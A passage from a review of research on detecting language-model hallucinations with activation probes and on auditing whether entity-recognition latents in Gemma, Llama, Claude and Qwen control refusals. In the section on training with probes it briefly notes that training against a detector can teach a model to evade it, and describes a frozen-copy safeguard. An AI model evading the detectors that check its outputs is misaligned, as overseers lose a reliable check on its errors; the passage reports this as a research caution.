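A recall of about 70% at a 10% false-positive rate is too low for many uses. If an answer contained 100 entities and 20 were false, the LoRA probe would catch about 14 of the false ones and wrongly flag 8 true ones.

Many false statements also contain no false entity. For example, a sentence can wrongly claim that a real scientist joined a real academy. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases, so the probes can learn to catch some of these errors, but the method is not designed for this.

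Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold and replacing the answer with an admission that it didn't know. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the share of questions that Llama-3.3-70B attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on those it attempted from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and right answers from about 21 to 10. Losing half the right answers may be acceptable where errors are dangerous, but the researchers consider it impractical for ordinary use.

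### Detecting errors in another model's text

A probe can also check text that a different model wrote. The detecting model reads the finished answer, and its probe scores each token. Obeso and colleagues tried this with LoRA probes on five models and found AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when the detector read its own answers.

The reading model has only the text and its own knowledge of the subject, with no access to what happened inside the writing model. The probes must therefore rely largely on general signs of falsehood, such as an implausible date or an oddly specific detail. Obeso and colleagues draw much the same conclusion. This reliance weakens the case for treating a successful probe as evidence of self-knowledge.

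Another possibility is that models tend to lack the same facts, so that one model's ignorance is a good guide to another's. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own vectors or another model's vectors from reading the question alone. The two kinds of probe did about equally well overall. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which could hide any information found only in a model's own vectors.

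All the probes did much worse on the questions where the models differed. On these questions, probes using a model's own vectors had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. The advantage in factual recall, the ability Ferrando studied, is the part of the signal that best fits his idea of self-knowledge.

Transfer also depends on the second model reading the text. When *CHORD* (2026) applied detectors trained on one model's vectors directly to another model's, the AUROC fell almost to 0.5. Different models evidently encode similar information in different directions.

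The reading model can be small. Singh and Paudel's *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) compared reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and found that AUROC varied by only 2.3 points. But some of the features it used measure attention to a source document, and checking an answer against a document takes less stored knowledge than checking it from memory. In *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), vectors from a smaller model located the start of Mistral 7B's hallucinations slightly better than Mistral's own vectors did, but Mistral's own worked slightly better with simpler detectors.

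### How far the results generalise

Detectors often fail on kinds of text they weren't trained on. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors built on individual neurons average an AUROC of 0.783 within a subject area and 0.563 across areas. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) describes failures even between similar question-answering tasks. The strong HealthBench result is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because LongFact++ already contains medical questions.

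Some benchmarks also make detection look easier than it is. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods and found that four of their six benchmarks put the answer text into the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a simple comparison of wording reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model. LongFact avoids this problem because models write their answers freely and the answers are labeled afterwards.

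On HaluBench, where models also write freely, probes trained on labelled examples still reached 0.91, while methods without labels scored near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers agree with source documents, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. A lack of data may partly explain these low scores, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on only 400 RAGTruth examples. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports successfully detecting hallucinations from a second model's vectors, largely on RAGTruth.

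Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied the form of the signal in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. Their ordinary linear probes reached 0.952, and removing a single direction from the vectors reduced detection to chance. The same caution applies here, because the models read answers supplied in true and false versions, some of them from two of the benchmarks that Hussain and Kantarcioglu criticise. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to this setting.

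A detector may also be good at finding the less dangerous errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) separated answers that express uncertainty from confident mistakes. Seven uncertainty-based detectors gave their highest average scores to the answers that admitted uncertainty. The uncertainty latent in Gemma 2B IT could have a similar weakness, given the text it activates on, although Ferrando and colleagues removed outright refusals from their test.

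Kim and colleagues also divided the confident mistakes by whether any rephrasing of the question produced the right answer. Among the uncertainty signals, those from internal activations best detected the mistakes that no rephrasing could fix. In these cases, the model most likely lacks the fact, and sampling more answers helps least.

### Training a model with the probes

This approach has also been used in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used LongFact++ to build probes for Gemma-3-12B-IT. One pair of probes finds doubtful claims, and a second pair scores the model's attempts to retract or correct them. Those scores are the reward in reinforcement learning. They cost roughly a hundredth as much as having a large model with web search judge every attempt.

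The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model making fewer errors unaided. Correcting errors as the model wrote its answer contributed 13, and the other 35 came from the rest of the answer becoming more accurate once the corrections were inserted. The number of claims in unaided answers hardly changed, so the model did not reduce its errors by becoming vaguer.

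The detector performed less well in live use than its test score suggested. Its AUROC was 0.94 on held-out examples where the claims were already marked. When the system had to find the claims itself in the trained model's answers, 85% of its warnings were correct, but it caught only 56% of the hallucinations. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They found no sign of evasion but caution that longer training might produce it.

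## Replications and audits: does the model rely on these signals?

Ferrando and colleagues claimed that their recognition latents do more than detect whether the model knows an entity. They wrote that the unknown-entity direction "plays a crucial role" in Gemma 2's knowledge refusals. In their audit of that work, Che and Li separate four claims that such a statement could include. The first is that a signal tracks a property, such as whether the model knows an entity. The second is that changing the signal controls a behaviour. The third is that the signal's ordinary values are sufficient to produce the behaviour. The fourth is that the model uses the signal, so that removing it changes what the model does.

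### Declining by default in Claude

The earliest outside support came from Anthropic's circuit tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from 2024. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which receive input from features that fire on any chat prompt, so declining seems to be the model's default. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies that he plays basketball.

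The researchers tested the circuit by intervening on it. Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin question made Claude name a sport, apparently at random, but activating the unknown-name features didn't make it decline the question about Jordan. Most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' activations on the original prompts, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. These results support tracking and control in a third model family, after Gemma and Llama, but leave open whether the features have the same effect at their ordinary activations.

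The circuit also suggests how a model can hallucinate about a name it recognises. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer.

Not every chat model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, 784 questions. The model declined 147, all about matters after its training cutoff. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got two-thirds wrong. An SAE dictionary contained latents that mark refusals but none that mark invented answers, so Kazei concluded that this model answers by default and needs a cue to decline. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude, declining 97.5% of the post-cutoff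 questions that it didn't answer correctly. Kazei attributes the difference to post-training.

### The same signal under different policies

If training sets the default, a model could recognise names well and still never decline. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found three such models. In the largest model from each of four families, a probe applied at the end of the question separated real Polish people and cities from invented ones with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93. Only Gemma-4-12B declined to answer any questions, while Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each gave 1,600 answers without a refusal.

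The prompt doesn't explain why the Bielik models rarely decline to answer. In Brzezinka's earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, they almost never declined, while Gemma-4-12B often did when given identical prompts. Gemma declined all five times for 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 obscure ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones. Whether Gemma declines also depends on more than recognition. In Brzezinka's later data, it declined between 52% and 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but 3% of the time for cities.

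Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B using the difference between the average vectors for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 0.24 to 1.00. Steering towards "familiar" lowered the rate for the others from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent invented biographies. Random directions of equal size never caused a refusal and often garbled the text.

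These pushes were much smaller than Ferrando's. With residual-stream vectors of 3,840 dimensions, the size of the push was

push ÷ length of the vector = |α| ÷ √3840

The extreme rates came from α = −24 and α = 8, which give about 0.39 and 0.13, compared with about 2 in Ferrando's steering. However, Brzezinka applied the push at every token while the model wrote its answer, and tested it on the same athletes used to derive the direction. Brzezinka acknowledges that this demonstrates control, not natural use. Showing natural use would require either interventions on the prompt alone, with new entities, or evidence that the signal mediates the decision.

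Kazei also steered Gemma 2 2B with pushes no longer than the vector. These turned 30% to 40% of its wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. In Qwen3-1.7B, a push of 0.9 times the vector's length made 97% of the replies open with a typical refusal phrase, such as "As of", but only 30% of the replies were refusals. Forcing the model to write the opening words, without changing its activations, worked about as well. Steering can therefore change how a reply begins without changing whether the model recognises the name.

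Steering can also act on a general tendency to decline. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, derived a direction for Qwen3-4B from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether the named entity was real or fictional. Steering the model along this direction raised or lowered refusals for lack of knowledge. But directions derived from unknown entities, ambiguous questions and harmful requests overlapped, and steering along one affected the other kinds of refusal.

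### Good detectors that steer badly

The signal that is easiest to detect in a model may not be the best one for steering it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Steering with the difference between the groups' average vectors was meant to make the model decline more often, but it declined less often. The researchers also amplified an SAE latent in layer 22, not one of Ferrando's, that fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Amplifying it to 50 times its normal strength did not change refusals.

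The perfect score may partly reflect how the names are spelled. "Norlandia" looks invented, and a classifier given only the letters of Brzezinka's real and invented names reached an AUROC of 0.786. Galeone and colleagues respond that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones.

They describe the failure in terms of the angle between two directions. They built a "detecting" direction from the model's output weights for cautious and confident opening words, and a "refusing" direction from the weights for refusing and compliant words. In four models, the cosine between the two was between 0.12 and 0.20, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. They take this as a sign that detecting and declining are separate computations.

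The choice of words explains much of that number. The detecting direction compares two lists of five words, and the refusing direction compares two lists of four. Both directions favour "I" and count against "The", but they treat "It" in opposite ways. If every word's output vector had the same length and stood at right angles to the others, these overlaps alone would give

cosine = (1 + 1 − 1)/(5 × 4) ÷ (√(2/5) × √(2/4)) ≈ 0.11

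The similar angle in four models is therefore weak evidence about how they represent recognition. The failed steering is better evidence, though it comes from one small model and short lists of questions.

The failure was also only partial. The detecting direction built from opening words reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. Turning it 15 degrees towards the refusing direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. These results count against assuming that every direction that tracks recognition will also control refusals. But a single direction can do both, as Brzezinka's did for Gemma-4-12B.

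Vicentino's 2026 workshop paper, *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated Ferrando's search in Qwen3.6-27B. The best single latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. An ordinary probe reached 0.887, but the difference was within the margin of error. As in Gemma 2, the signal was strongest in the middle layers. Steering with the best latent did not make the model's refusals match its knowledge any better.

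Removing 200 latents at once had a much larger effect than removing 200 random ones. But when Vicentino had the answers checked, the intervention turned out to have made the model invent more. Wrong answers about known entities had risen from 62% to 77%, and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The initial 8% is low for entities labelled as known, so the result may not carry over to questions the model can usually answer. For this model, the evidence still supports the claim that latents track whether an entity is known, but not the claim that a single latent controls refusals.

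### Testing the latents at natural values

Che and Li first reproduced the original evidence for Ferrando's own two latents in Gemma 2 2B. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised refusals from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. Ferrando's phrase-matching rule would have counted 92% of the steered responses as refusals, so the original scoring probably overstated the effect, though it was real and large.

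They then set the latent to fixed values at the last token of the name, using 400 new questions about unknown entities.

| Unknown-entity latent | Value | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | median 4.8, maximum 31.7 | 37.0% |
| High, but within the natural range | about 15.5 | 38.5% |
| As high as the published steering pushes it | about 117 | 49.0% |

Within the natural range, refusals changed by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Only a value almost four times the natural maximum clearly increased refusals, by 12 points. The published steering, which also steers the tokens after the name, increased them by 46 points. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but most of the steering effect probably comes from those later tokens, whereas Ferrando selected the latent for its behavior on the name.

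This objection applies less to Ferrando's attention experiments. Che and Li found that adding one unit of the latent's direction raises its reading by about 0.28, so the published refusal steering, at a strength of 400, adds about 113. The attention experiments used a strength of 100, which adds about 28 and raises a typical name's reading to roughly the top of the natural range. The audit did not test attention, so the claim that the latents change how much attention a name receives still stands.

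In a different experiment, Che and Li tested the known-entity latent using questions that referred to the same video game by a common or a rare name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Over 500 such pairs, the model was right 11.2 points more often with the common name, which also raised the latent's value. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 points, while copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The information that helps the model answer is therefore present at that token, but this latent doesn't carry it. This is evidence against the idea that raising the latent is enough to improve recall, but weaker evidence against the claim about refusals, because the whole vector also contains the game's attributes, which no recognition signal could supply.

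### Installing, removing and restoring

The main test compares matched questions of the same type, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. There are three ways to intervene:

- Installation gives the known entity the latent value recorded for the unknown one. If the model now declines as often as it does for unknown entities, that value is sufficient.
- Removal gives the unknown entity the value recorded for the known one. If refusals fall, the model was using the latent.
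- Rescue starts with an edit in an earlier layer that lowers refusals. The researcher then restores the signal's natural value in a later layer while leaving the earlier edit in place. If refusals return, the effect of the earlier edit passed through the signal.

Che and Li express installation and removal as shares of the natural difference in refusals:

share = change caused by the edit ÷ natural difference between known and unknown

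Gemma declined 45 of 148 questions about known entities and 86 of the 148 matched questions about unknown ones, a difference of 41. Installing the unknown-entity latent's value caused 13 new refusals and removed 8 existing ones. The net gain of 5 refusals is about 12% of that difference.

The researchers also tested "dense" directions, each the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown entities, to check whether a broader signal would do better. They included 147 latents for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model, as an example of a successful result. The table gives the shares with 95% intervals. The rescue share is the fraction of the earlier edit's effect that restoring the signal reverses.

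| Signal | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
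| Agreement latents, Pythia-70M | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

All four intervals for Ferrando's latents include zero, although the one for removing the known-entity latent barely does. So the audit finds no clear evidence that either latent is sufficient for refusals at the name, or that the model uses it there.

The dense directions give opposite results in the two models. In Llama, installing the direction's value reproduces nearly the whole difference, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing it eliminates over half the difference, but installing it adds only about a quarter. Differences in redundancy could explain this. If either of two signals is enough to make a model decline, installing one has the full effect, and removing one has none because the other remains. If the model needs both signals, removing one has the full effect and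 installing one has none.

Either signal seems to be enough in Llama, while both seem necessary in Gemma. This interpretation doesn't fit perfectly, because restoring the signal in Llama should then have brought back most of the lost refusals, but it brought back only 13 of 50.

### How far the audit reaches

Ferrando's best evidence that the model relies on these signals came from removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights. Che and Li's audit neither repeats nor contradicts that experiment, because it edits a single token in a single layer. In one of their control experiments, they fitted a direction for refusals that follow an instruction not to answer. Removing its natural value at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while deleting the direction at every layer and token lowered them by 45. So a latent that has a small effect when edited at the name could have a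 larger one when edited across the whole prompt and reply.

Other components may also compensate for a removed signal. Che and Li acknowledge that this could hide part of the effect, especially in Llama. But compensation better explains a weak effect from removing a signal than from installing one, and Ferrando's latents have weak effects in both cases.

With only 148 pairs, the intervals are wide enough that either latent could account for as much as a quarter to two-fifths of the difference in refusals, depending on the test. They do rule out that setting either latent at the name accounts for most of the difference. Removing Gemma's dense direction had a clear effect on the same 148 pairs, so the test can detect some effects.

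That effect is also the best reason to think that Ferrando's latents are fragments of a broader representation. Changing one fragment would leave the rest in place. The dense direction captures more of the difference between known and unknown names, and Gemma's refusals depend on it at the same token Ferrando studied. This supports the idea that Gemma uses recognition information at the end of a name, but it doesn't prove that one particular latent plays a "crucial role". The natural next experiment would be to install and remove a whole group of recognition latents at natural values, as Che and Li did for agreement, both on the name and on the tokens after it.
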